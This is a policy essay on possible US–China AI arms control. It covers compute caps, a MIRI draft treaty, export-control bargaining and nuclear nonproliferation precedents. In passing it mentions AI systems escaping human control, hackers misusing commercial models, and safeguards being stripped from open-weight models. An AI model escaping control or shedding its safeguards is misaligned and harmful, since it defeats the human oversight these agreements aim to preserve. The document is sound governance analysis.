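Schelling and Halperin saw hostility as the reason for arms control, since friends have no need to limit the weapons they might use on each other. Colin Gray disagreed, and thought that hostile political aims make arms control fail. Schelling and Halperin's argument requires a danger that both sides would give something up to reduce. Whether AI meets that condition depends on what each government believes. If leaders in both capitals think a race could end in catastrophe for both, a limit on compute makes sense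 even if each still hopes to outdo the other. If they see AI mainly as a prize, the argument gives them little reason to accept a cap.

AI also differs from missiles in that private companies build it and own most of the compute that a treaty would restrict, whereas the two superpowers owned the weapons that SALT restricted. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) describe the leading AI laboratories as powerful actors that can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design rules. They write that a laboratory's decision about whether and how to release a model can directly affect the risks from weapons of mass destruction. Governments that negotiate only after a dangerous release would be too late, and any agreement would have to bind companies that did not sign it.

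### From notification to caps

The weakest measure would be for each government to notify the other before a very large training run starts. Each would give up only some secrecy. This would be a confidence-building measure, which reduces risk through openness and cooperation rather than agreed limits. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control on AI, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology, but they note that confidence-building measures were an important tool throughout the Cold War.

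The United States could gain from openness even if it trusted China very little. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former officials argued in July 2026 that AI safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. If each country notified the other of its training runs, American officials could learn roughly how much compute Chinese laboratories were using, which they now have to estimate. But the notices would not slow either country down, and each might speed up when it learned what the other was training.

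A cap on training compute sets the maximum number of arithmetic operations, usually called FLOP (floating-point operations), that a developer may use to train one model. Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted an early version in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, borrowing principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Most later proposals also use training thresholds, according to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). The review calls a threshold an "initial filter" for models that may be dangerous, because training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

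Some treaty drafters would count only the computing used for initial training, while others would also count what developers use to improve a model afterwards and to run it. A treaty that counted only initial training would weaken as companies moved more of their computing to the later stages. SALT I weakened in a similar way as warheads multiplied, because it limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile.

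A cap on chip holdings would be the strongest measure and the one most like SALT. Inspectors would only have to establish that a chip existed, not what it was doing. But a cap would also have greater drawbacks, since a country with fewer chips could run less AI for hospitals and businesses as well as train less of it. Some proposals therefore count chips without capping them. One is the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan summarises. Under this plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matched the best human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count the chips, and developers could train models only in audited data centres.

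### The MIRI draft treaty

Scher and colleagues wrote a full treaty text. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its executive council. The council could later admit other states. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

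The treaty's upper limit is low enough that it would forbid anyone to train DeepSeek's R1 model again at its original scale, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at half their top speed would need roughly four years to perform 10^24 operations, so a single hidden cluster of that size could not easily complete a banned run. But it could reach 10^22 in about two weeks, so a developer could secretly carry out a small run that required approval. The coalition would try to locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and check how their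 owners used them, at first by giving inspectors continuing physical access.

Unlike SALT, this proposal would let a member own as many chips as it liked if it kept them where inspectors could watch them. Scher and colleagues at MIRI considered the objection that this leaves too little time to respond to breakout, since a country that threw out the inspectors would already have the chips it needed. If members dismantled their chips and the industry behind them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The team rejected dismantling because it would also end the safe uses of AI. Their proposal relies instead on monitoring and on the will to enforce the rules.

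Better algorithms would soon weaken these thresholds. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take only 10^22 in a little over four years and would no longer be monitored. The draft therefore also restricts research on more capable general AI, and would enforce this through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. These restrictions are probably its most intrusive part, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike them but see no way to do without them.

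The draft relies on supplier denial for states that refuse to join. Members would withhold AI chips and chipmaking equipment from them, could add sanctions, and might eventually act to disrupt a project heading toward superintelligence. The United States and China would accept limits while denying chips to others, and Scher and colleagues think both are necessary. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the two countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

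They acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful AI, end the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and hurt financial markets, and that it might last for decades. They also concede that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to it, so they propose starting with openness and confidence-building and adding restrictions later.

*The Closing Window* (2026) starts from the same design but has the more modest aim of preserving governments' ability to restrain AI in case they later decide they must. Delay makes this harder, because once somebody has trained a dangerous model, officials have to watch even the small clusters that can run it. A government not yet convinced of the danger could still want to know where the chips are.

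### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. None of the agreements they announced limits compute.

At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Stan reports that they signed nothing on the subject and the US trade representative said chip controls did not come up. Both governments said they would build a relationship of "strategic stability". In arms control, the phrase usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first, but Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* notes that here it referred as much to politics and economics as to the military balance.

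Officials held the first AI dialogue in September, as part of the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two leaders made the dialogue ongoing and set the next round for November. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

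Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described the plans in more detail on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This exchange could become a first step toward the kind of openness Scher and colleagues want, but it does not commit anyone to delay a release or train a smaller model.

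At the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Neither government has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

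The pledge fits Schelling and Halperin's definition, since both countries would suffer if a machine started a war by mistake. But it covers how armed forces use AI and does not limit compute. The American rule on rented chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent defends both policies. He says that the agreement has nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This is close to what McGuire recommends.

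The Chinese government has shown no more interest in a cap. Stan reports that Beijing dismissed the AI industry's own proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering. It may really see the proposal that way, or it may distrust any slowdown that begins while American companies are ahead.

### Why a leader would accept limits

The obvious objection is that the United States has no reason to stop a race it is winning. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. Nuclear history gives the objection some support. Fujimoto and Benz write that American policy in the 1940s and 1950s aimed to lock in a nuclear advantage. The era of arms control began only after most of that advantage was gone and new weapons had made both sides less secure.

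The best reply is that the objection confuses stopping alone with stopping together. Gan models both cases, with a follower that begins six months behind and at first gets about 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops alone, the follower catches up in 12 months. If both stop, the leader keeps its lead, and both sides save the cost of the race and face less risk of catastrophe while safety research continues. The leader is then better off than if both had raced.

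Each country could still gain by cheating, so they would have to monitor each other. In Gan's model, an agreement can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. Even then it might not hold, because a country that expects its rival to race does best to race as well.

The agreement also becomes harder to keep over time. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause and that compute doubles every six months. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a cheater could advance and the less time the other side would have to respond. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to under six after two years. With Gan's main figures, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. It can last almost 32 months if monitoring costs half as much, but cannot begin if monitoring costs twice as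 much. Both periods are much shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A.

Because growth in compute shortens the response time, a cap on chip holdings should help an agreement last. This is a good argument for the strongest kind of limit, even though that limit would cost the most and few people propose it.

Gan's numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. The main case assumes that an unrestrained race has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, which Gan treats as the upper end of a range. A president who thinks the chance is close to zero would see little to gain from a pause. The disagreement about whether the leader should accept limits is therefore largely about how dangerous AI is.

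What happens to the American lead also depends on the limit. If both countries pause where they are, as in Gan's model, the United States stays ahead. If both must keep training runs below 10^24 FLOP, as in the MIRI draft, its lead in training largely loses its value. American negotiators would presumably want the first arrangement and Chinese negotiators the second. They might settle on unequal ceilings, as in SALT I, but China would need something in return.

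Waiting until the two countries are equal might make both more willing to negotiate, as it did in the Cold War, but in Gan's model it would also make an agreement harder to keep. A follower with as much compute as the leader, though still six months behind in ability, would catch up with a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. So if the American government expects to want limits eventually, it has a reason to seek them while it is still ahead. It also has a reason to keep restricting China's access to chips in the meantime, because slowing China's own research gives the United States longer to respond if China cheats.

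## The case for denial now as leverage for limits later

Some people think the United States should deny China advanced chips now and use the pressure to get an agreement on mutual limits later. In their view, the controls make an unrestrained race worse for China than a deal. If Washington lifted them before talks began, China could race on better terms and would have less reason to sign. They would keep the controls until there is an agreement, just as governments normally give up weapons as part of a treaty and not beforehand.

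The argument has a trading version and a pressure version. In the trading version, Washington would ease the controls in return for Chinese limits on AI. In the pressure version, Washington would keep the controls, and China would accept limits on its own AI in order to limit American AI, because it feared the American lead.

McGuire makes the fullest case for pressure in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He sees three ways to make Beijing negotiate in good faith. Washington could loosen the controls and hope, wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis, or tighten the controls and widen its lead, which he recommends. He puts the lead at eight months and thinks much stricter controls could extend it to 18 or 24. China might then see American AI as such a danger that it would accept limits on itself to get even modest limits on the United States. McGuire also expects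 China would be more likely to comply, because it would fear that the United States could use its superior models to detect cheating.

McGuire's historical example supports this only in part. He writes that American and Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, then produced a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within nine months. The United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons at the time, but McGuire attributes the agreements to the fear both sides felt. The Soviet Union also spent the following years catching up.

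### NATO's 1979 decision

Supporters could find a closer precedent in NATO's December 1979 response to the SS-20, a new Soviet missile that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO ministers decided to station American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe while pursuing arms control "to obviate the need for such deployments" (NATO, *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers in Brussels*, 1979). NATO would begin deploying in 1983 unless the Soviet Union had stopped deploying SS-20s by then.

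Talks opened in November 1981 but made no progress. According to the encyclopedia article *NATO Double-Track Decision*, the Soviet Union broke them off in 1983 after the West German parliament approved deployment of the missiles. In December 1987 the two superpowers signed a treaty to destroy all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles.

The precedent shows that pressure can be combined with an offer, and that talks can resume after a walkout. How much the missiles contributed is less clear, because Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, also had other reasons to want better relations with the West.

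Chip controls also differ from the NATO missiles in ways that weaken the comparison. NATO told Moscow what it had to do to avoid the deployment, while Washington has never said what China could do to end the controls. NATO's pressure grew as the missiles arrived, but pressure from chip controls should fall as China learns to make its own chips. In 1987 both sides gave up the same kind of weapon, whereas easing chip controls would give China more of what a compute treaty is supposed to limit. Negotiators could avoid this problem by allowing imported chips only in monitored data centres, though China would presumably value those chips less.

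### What happened in Geneva

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. People often cite these talks as proof that Beijing will not discuss AI safety while US controls on advanced chips stand. The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026) contains the clearest report of a refusal. Citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, it reports that the United States sent security officials and technical experts, while China sent political officials who refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted the controls.

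Neither government's account mentions a refusal. The Chinese account, as translated by Geopolitechs, says both sides presented their views on AI risks and governance, and that China took a "stern stance" on American restrictions. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) calls the discussion "candid and constructive". Both accounts list officials from China's science ministry and internet regulator as well as diplomats. Governments tend to make such meetings sound better than they were, so the official accounts do not disprove the story. But McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China in the Biden White House, says only that the Chinese diplomats complained about the controls. The refusal is therefore less well established than the complaint.

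The Geneva talks also provide little evidence of what China would have conceded in exchange for relief, because Washington was not offering any. In Singer (2026), *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a Carnegie Endowment researcher recalls that a "chips for safety" deal was rejected in 2024 and argues that it should be rejected again.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who runs the AI Policy Network, argues instead in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) that Geneva produced nothing "because there was no leverage". That seems doubtful, because the controls had already been in force for 19 months and barred the H200, which Washington now allows China to buy. If China is more willing to talk in 2026, the reason is probably something other than leverage. Singer points out that China has begun to invest more in AI safety, and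 that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC in *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) that the talks were possible "because we are in the lead".

### What relief is worth to Beijing

The trading version works only if China wants relief badly enough to accept limits in return. Some evidence from 2026 suggests that it does. When Beall met Communist Party advisers and heads of AI laboratories in China, they all brought up the export controls, followed by the restrictions on remote computing and the blacklisting of companies. After the November rule on rented chips, Beijing accused Washington of using national security as a pretext and threatened countermeasures, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in China Money Network's *Xi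 Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls".

On the other hand, Beijing has been turning chips away. Bessent told CNBC in November that there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne. The research firm Trivium China concluded in May that easing the controls was no longer a top priority for Beijing (*Chip export controls absent from China-US summit*, 2026). The firm thinks Chinese officials will tolerate the existing controls while their own companies catch up, provided Washington does not escalate sharply. Chinese officials also disagree with their own industry about American chips. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes leading AI companies that want the chips and security hawks who fear depending on them.

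So Beijing seems to care more about preventing new controls than about buying the chips on offer. It would probably value chipmaking machines more than finished chips, since machines would help it build its own industry. Of all the possible concessions, selling those machines would also do the most to end American leverage permanently.

China may have easier ways to get relief from export controls than accepting limits on AI. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* interprets the American decision to allow H20 sales again in 2025 partly as acknowledging China's own leverage, which includes licences for critical raw materials and antitrust investigations. If Beijing can get controls eased by threatening to withhold minerals, it has less reason to accept a cap on compute.

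The pressure version does not depend on relief, but it works only if China's fear of American AI outweighs its distrust of the United States. Tong Zhao, an arms-control specialist at Carnegie, says in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists are generally wary of agreements with a technologically superior country. The Economist says the "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century have made Chinese officials wary of deals that might slow their country's development. Beall met this wariness when he told a Chinese counterpart how long Washington and Moscow had taken to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." A wider American lead could increase both the fear and the distrust.

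### What Washington could promise

A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to doubt that relief from export controls would last. Washington has reversed itself on the H20 and the H200 since early 2025, and it tightened the rules on rented chips three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. If Congress passes the bill that would let it block licences, no president alone will be able to guarantee sales. A law that ended specific controls once China met specific obligations would make a promise of relief more credible, but the bills now before Congress mainly restrict sales.

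Washington could partly solve this by releasing chips in batches, one each time China completed a step. Neither side would then lose much if the other backed out. Batches would help because chips keep working for years after delivery, whatever happens to the policy. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) notes that DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips it imported before the United States tightened its export rules in 2023. Chipmaking machines would suit this arrangement less well, because their makers have to keep servicing them.

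A harder problem is that many supporters of the controls do not want them to end. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said in 2022 that the United States would "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain basic technologies. No Chinese promise about AI safety could satisfy that aim. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, proposes to allow chip sales only while American data centres have at least ten times as much AI compute as Chinese ones. Phillips-Robins and Tan would accept a ratio of around eight or nine to one. Both proposals make sales depend on the size of the lead, not on how China behaves. They therefore leave no room for linkage, the practice of making access to technology depend on a rival's conduct in another field. Under Moolenaar's rule, China could lose access because its own factories had produced more chips.

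Most people who favour talks do not want to trade away the controls either. McGuire wants the talks to exclude them. Beall wants them to tighten while the two countries cooperate only on the weaponisation of AI and on systems that escape human control. Dodge and Hochberg oppose limits on AI altogether. McGuire's position is consistent, because he expects pressure to be enough without a trade. But anyone who defends the controls as something to trade away later needs a future government willing to do so.

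The pressure version could also weaken Washington's motive to make a deal. alesziegler, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the better the controls work, the bigger the lead the United States would have to give up in an equal deal, and the less willing it would be to make one. The writer suggests that this may be why the nuclear treaties came only after the Soviet Union had more or less caught up. An unequal deal would require Washington to give up less, but alesziegler doubts that China would accept a permanently inferior position.

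### How the deal disappears

Relief from export controls is worth roughly the difference between the computing China could have with foreign chips and what it can have without them. As Chinese factories improve, an offer of the same foreign chips is worth less. Companies that have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips also have less reason to switch back.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a bargain. Suppose that limits on AI would leave China 60 points worse off, after accounting for any safety it gains. Relief that is certain to last is worth 100 points today and loses a fifth of its value each year. China signs if it gets at least 60 points in return.

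| Years from now | Relief certain to last | Relief with a 70% chance of lasting | Certain relief plus growing fear of American AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 56 | 90 |
| 2 | 64 | 45 | 84 |
| 3 | 51 | 36 | 81 |
| 4 | 41 | 29 | 81 |

If China fully trusts the promise of lasting relief, a deal is possible for two years but no longer by the third. If it sees only a 70 percent chance that relief will last, a deal is possible only now. Below 60 percent, no deal is possible, even now. These results assume that a broken promise gives China nothing and that China stays bound by the deal even if Washington breaks its word. If China could leave as soon as that happened, it could accept worse odds.

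The last column adds McGuire's mechanism. It assumes that the American lead keeps growing, so limits on American AI become worth another 10 points to China each year. China now stays willing throughout, but the United States also has to agree. Suppose the United States gains 85 points from Chinese limits and loses 50 points today by easing the controls and limiting its own AI. If that loss grows by 10 points each year as the American lead grows, it reaches 90 points by the fourth year, and Washington refuses because it would lose more than it gains.

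In practice, how fast relief loses value depends on which chips Washington offers. According to Phillips-Robins and Tan, the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's 910C, and Nvidia's newer chips are likely to pull further ahead of Huawei's. Access to the H200 will probably lose value quickly, while access to Nvidia's latest chips could gain value for a few years.

An agreement would also have to last once China had signed it. In Gan's main example, matched safety research that both countries could verify would keep a pause worthwhile for about 25 months instead of 19. But this research would not give China a reason to sign.

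### The Chatham House critique

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), an article from the London think tank Chatham House, questions whether the controls give Washington much leverage. It argues that smuggling makes them hard to enforce and that developers can increasingly improve models through better algorithms instead of more chips. DeepSeek, for example, released a competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals. The article adds that countries also compete over how quickly people and businesses adopt AI, where smaller models can be very useful. It calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and proposes additional controls, such as thresholds on training compute and checks on who uses advanced models through the cloud.

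McGuire answers that the loopholes are a policy choice that Washington can reverse. He estimates that China will make only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Supporters can add that American companies can also use efficient algorithms, and can run them on far more chips. Widespread adoption also takes a lot of computing power to run the models for all those users. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls probably limit the computing available to Chinese companies.

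These are good replies to the claim that chips no longer matter. They do less to answer the complaint about erratic policy, because McGuire's plan needs several years of consistent tightening and the US government has rarely been consistent. Chatham House is also right that chips will not be a permanent chokepoint. A temporary chokepoint can still be useful in a negotiation, but anyone who plans to trade it away has reason to start negotiating sooner than McGuire would.

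## The case for joint US–Chinese restraint toward third countries

The United States and China could jointly limit the compute that all other countries get while continuing to compete with each other, instead of striking a bargain over chips that would change what China has. Washington and Moscow did this with nuclear weapons while their own arsenals were still growing. The arrangement amounts to supplier denial with both rivals as suppliers, as in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and neither would have to cap its own compute.

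### Mallaby's proposal and McGuire's replies

Sebastian Mallaby argued for this approach when he interviewed McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations. He worries most about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot switch the model off if somebody misuses it. Mallaby contrasted this with a recent cyberattack in Mexico, in which hackers used models from Anthropic and OpenAI and both companies cut off their access.

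Mallaby proposes that both countries restrict powerful open-weight models at home and press everyone else to do the same. He thinks an American ban alone would be pointless because people would download Chinese models. He says the two countries together could impose the rule on most of the world, since developers elsewhere depend on American chips and data centres and only China has any hope of building an independent industry. In return, the two would help supply AI to any country that accepted the rule. He bases the proposal on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons can receive civilian nuclear technology if they promise not to build a bomb.

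Mallaby also made the case in a New York Times op-ed. According to The Wire China, he argued that the chip controls have failed and that the two countries should negotiate on AI safety as the Cold War superpowers did on nuclear weapons. He would scrap the controls in exchange for a joint strategy, according to a summary in Financial Radars' *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China*. But Washington and Beijing could restrict dangerous open models without changing chip sales, if both wanted to.

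McGuire agrees that powerful open models are dangerous and that parts of the nuclear bargain could apply to AI. He objects mainly to giving China chips in exchange, and questions why China would keep its side of the deal if it used them to pull ahead. He adds that the best open models come from China, so slowing Chinese AI is, for now, the most direct way to slow open models. He also notes that China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature.

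The 1992 date supports McGuire less than it seems to. It shows that two powers can start such a regime without every important state. But in 1968 China was one of the third countries, and the country in China's present position was the Soviet Union, which helped write the treaty. American officials later concluded that China, while still outside the treaty, had helped Pakistan design a nuclear weapon, which suggests that leaving out a capable supplier can undermine such a regime.

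McGuire's point about slowing Chinese AI also has limits. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's most advanced model on a widely watched coding leaderboard. The American controls were then almost four years old. McGuire expects better algorithms to put dangerous abilities into models small enough to run on a personal computer, and says he doesn't think anyone has a good answer to that.

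### The failed approach of 1963

When the United States first tried to recruit Moscow against a third country, the target was China. In January 1963 John F. Kennedy told his National Security Council that the main purpose of negotiating a nuclear test ban with the Soviet Union was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. The next day Averell Harriman, his ambassador-at-large, suggested that Washington and Moscow together could "compel China to stop nuclear development", if necessary by threatening to destroy its facilities (National Security Archive, 2001).

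American military chiefs studied measures against China ranging from propaganda to blockades and air strikes. They thought Soviet cooperation might decide whether China gave in quickly or the conflict escalated, but they doubted that the Soviets would help. In May, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, proposed a private exchange on the subject to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin complained instead about the multilateral force, an American plan for a NATO missile force in which West Germany would have some say. The Soviet government feared a nuclear-armed West Germany and saw no reason to help the United States with China while the plan stood. Kennedy wondered aloud about giving up the plan, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

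Harriman travelled to Moscow in July to complete the test ban. Kennedy had told him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wouldn't discuss it. He said a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained, and he would not even admit to being worried, according to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014). Some American officials had even considered arranging with Moscow an "accidental" bombing. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

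Khrushchev was probably worried about the Chinese nuclear programme, since he had already cut off Soviet help to it. But a Chinese delegation had just broken off bitter ideological talks in Moscow, and he could hardly plot with the Americans against another communist state. Washington had asked him to act against his own difficult ally and had offered nothing on West Germany, the American ally he feared.

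### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once the Johnson administration stopped pursuing the multilateral force, a proposed NATO nuclear fleet that would have included West Germany. By the end of 1966, Washington and Moscow had agreed on the central text, which barred nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone and barred other parties from acquiring them. Moscow, for its part, tolerated NATO's existing arrangements, under which the United States kept nuclear weapons in allied countries but retained control of them.

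In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They left the article on inspections blank because West Germany and its neighbours already had a joint inspection system and wanted to keep it. The two governments filled the gap in January 1968. Meanwhile, states without nuclear weapons pressed for something in return and obtained a right to peaceful nuclear technology, a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and a term of 25 years instead of an unlimited one. West Germany signed in 1969. India refused, and France and China did not join until 1992.

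### The London talks and the Kalahari test site

India's nuclear test in May 1974 used plutonium from a Canadian reactor and heavy water from the United States. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger responded by organising talks among the main nuclear exporters. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) quotes him as saying that no country's nuclear capability would threaten the United States "before it threatens fifty other countries". He therefore wanted others to share the work, starting with Moscow and Paris.

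The Soviet Union was not yet a major nuclear exporter, but Kissinger's advisers assumed it should be in the group from the start. They were unsure how Moscow would react to being the only communist government among American allies, and suggested promising that Soviet allies could join later. Moscow agreed within about two months, but France took longer. French diplomats feared being part of a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and France agreed to take part only after Kissinger promised decisions by consensus, confidential meetings and no interference with contracts it had already signed.

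*Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal*, sent to Kissinger, reported that the seven governments at the April 1975 meeting generally agreed to make buyers promise not to use what they bought for nuclear explosives. The guidelines of that autumn added inspections and restraint over sensitive technology, both of which the Nuclear Suppliers Group still applies, but France blocked a rule requiring buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors. George Vest, the State Department official who ran the American side, wrote that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing the technology itself.

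In an essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Bidgood and Potter write that the Soviet Union regularly sided at these meetings with the governments that wanted strict export rules. They add that it worked with Washington more often than France, West Germany or Japan did, though all three were American allies.

The superpowers also worked together on South Africa. In early August 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Jimmy Carter that his government had detected a nuclear test site there. According to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023), he asked the United States and others for "energetic efforts" to stop a new nuclear state from emerging. A Soviet satellite had passed over the site, in the Kalahari Desert, on 3 and 4 July. An American satellite also photographed it on 4 July, but historians do not know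 when anyone in Washington first examined the pictures.

About a week after Brezhnev's message, Carter replied that American reconnaissance had confirmed the finding, according to a contemporary press report, *S.A. action eases East-West strain*. Western governments pressed South Africa, and on 23 August Carter announced that South Africa had denied any intention of developing nuclear explosives. The country did not carry out the test.

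The two governments cooperated while they were backing opposite sides in the Horn of Africa and their talks on their own arsenals had stalled. The Soviet press accused the West of helping the South African programme, but Bidgood and Potter write that Soviet officials were privately ready to discuss intelligence and probably risked exposing a spy in South Africa. During much of the Carter and Reagan presidencies, senior officials from the two countries met every six months to discuss non-proliferation, and the cooperation continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

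Joint US–Soviet pressure did not stop South Africa from getting the bomb. American intelligence judged in 1977 that outsiders could delay the programme but not prevent it, according to Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb*. South Africa built six weapons in the 1980s and then dismantled them. The pressure was a limited success, though both superpowers presumably preferred a delayed and untested arsenal to an open test in 1977.

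### Why the superpowers cooperated

Older explanations in political science treat the Non-Proliferation Treaty either as a grand bargain that most states joined because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers, or as a cartel that the superpowers forced on everyone else. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines the two in a game-theoretic model. In the model, most states comply willingly as long as they expect their neighbours to comply too, but a few want the bomb regardless and must be coerced.

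That coercion requires the superpowers to collude, partly to share the burden and partly so that neither can exploit the other. If Washington punished a state for seeking the bomb and Moscow then offered that state its friendship, Washington's efforts would have given its rival a new client. Coercion is also practical only if few states hold out, so the bargain and the cartel depend on each other. Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on data about how the superpowers reacted when states stayed out of the treaty or broke it, and concluded that the treaty substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

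They argue that the superpowers began to collude because newly nuclear allies had become hard to manage. France defied the United States within NATO, and China broke with the Soviet Union. In a related account, which reviewers discuss in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the historian Francis Gavin describes how the United States used treaties, threats and security guarantees to keep nuclear weapons from friends as well as enemies. He calls this strategy "inhibition" and ranks it alongside containing communism and promoting open markets. He thinks it became a much higher priority in the mid-1960s because of the Chinese bomb and West German interest in one.

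Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers, disagrees about the cause. While the Soviet Union could barely strike American territory, Washington could share some control of nuclear weapons with its allies to strengthen NATO. Once Soviet missiles could reach the United States, any war might destroy it, and letting even a few allies fire nuclear weapons on their own became an intolerable risk. Nuti also thinks the Soviet government cared about West Germany all along and much less about China. The events of 1963 support him on this, since Dobrynin answered a question about China by complaining about West Germany.

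Nuti adds that both governments put their wider strategic aims first when these clashed with non-proliferation. Another reviewer, Hal Brands, gives an American example. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said of American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

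This record suggests three conditions for cooperation: the superpowers feared what third states would do with the bomb, they had enough control over their allies to hold them back, and few countries could supply the technology. These conditions were not always fully met. Moscow would not act on its fear of China in 1963, and France could weaken the export rules in 1975.

### Whether AI meets the same conditions

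Julia Macdonald, a third reviewer, asked in 2017 whether rising powers such as China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union had. The two countries do share some fears about AI. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* argues that Beijing has too much at stake in working supply chains and the Communist Party's survival to let loose an AI catastrophe it could not contain. These interests make China unlikely to release such a system on purpose, but they are weaker evidence that Beijing would notice the danger in time or accept an American view of which models are too dangerous to publish.

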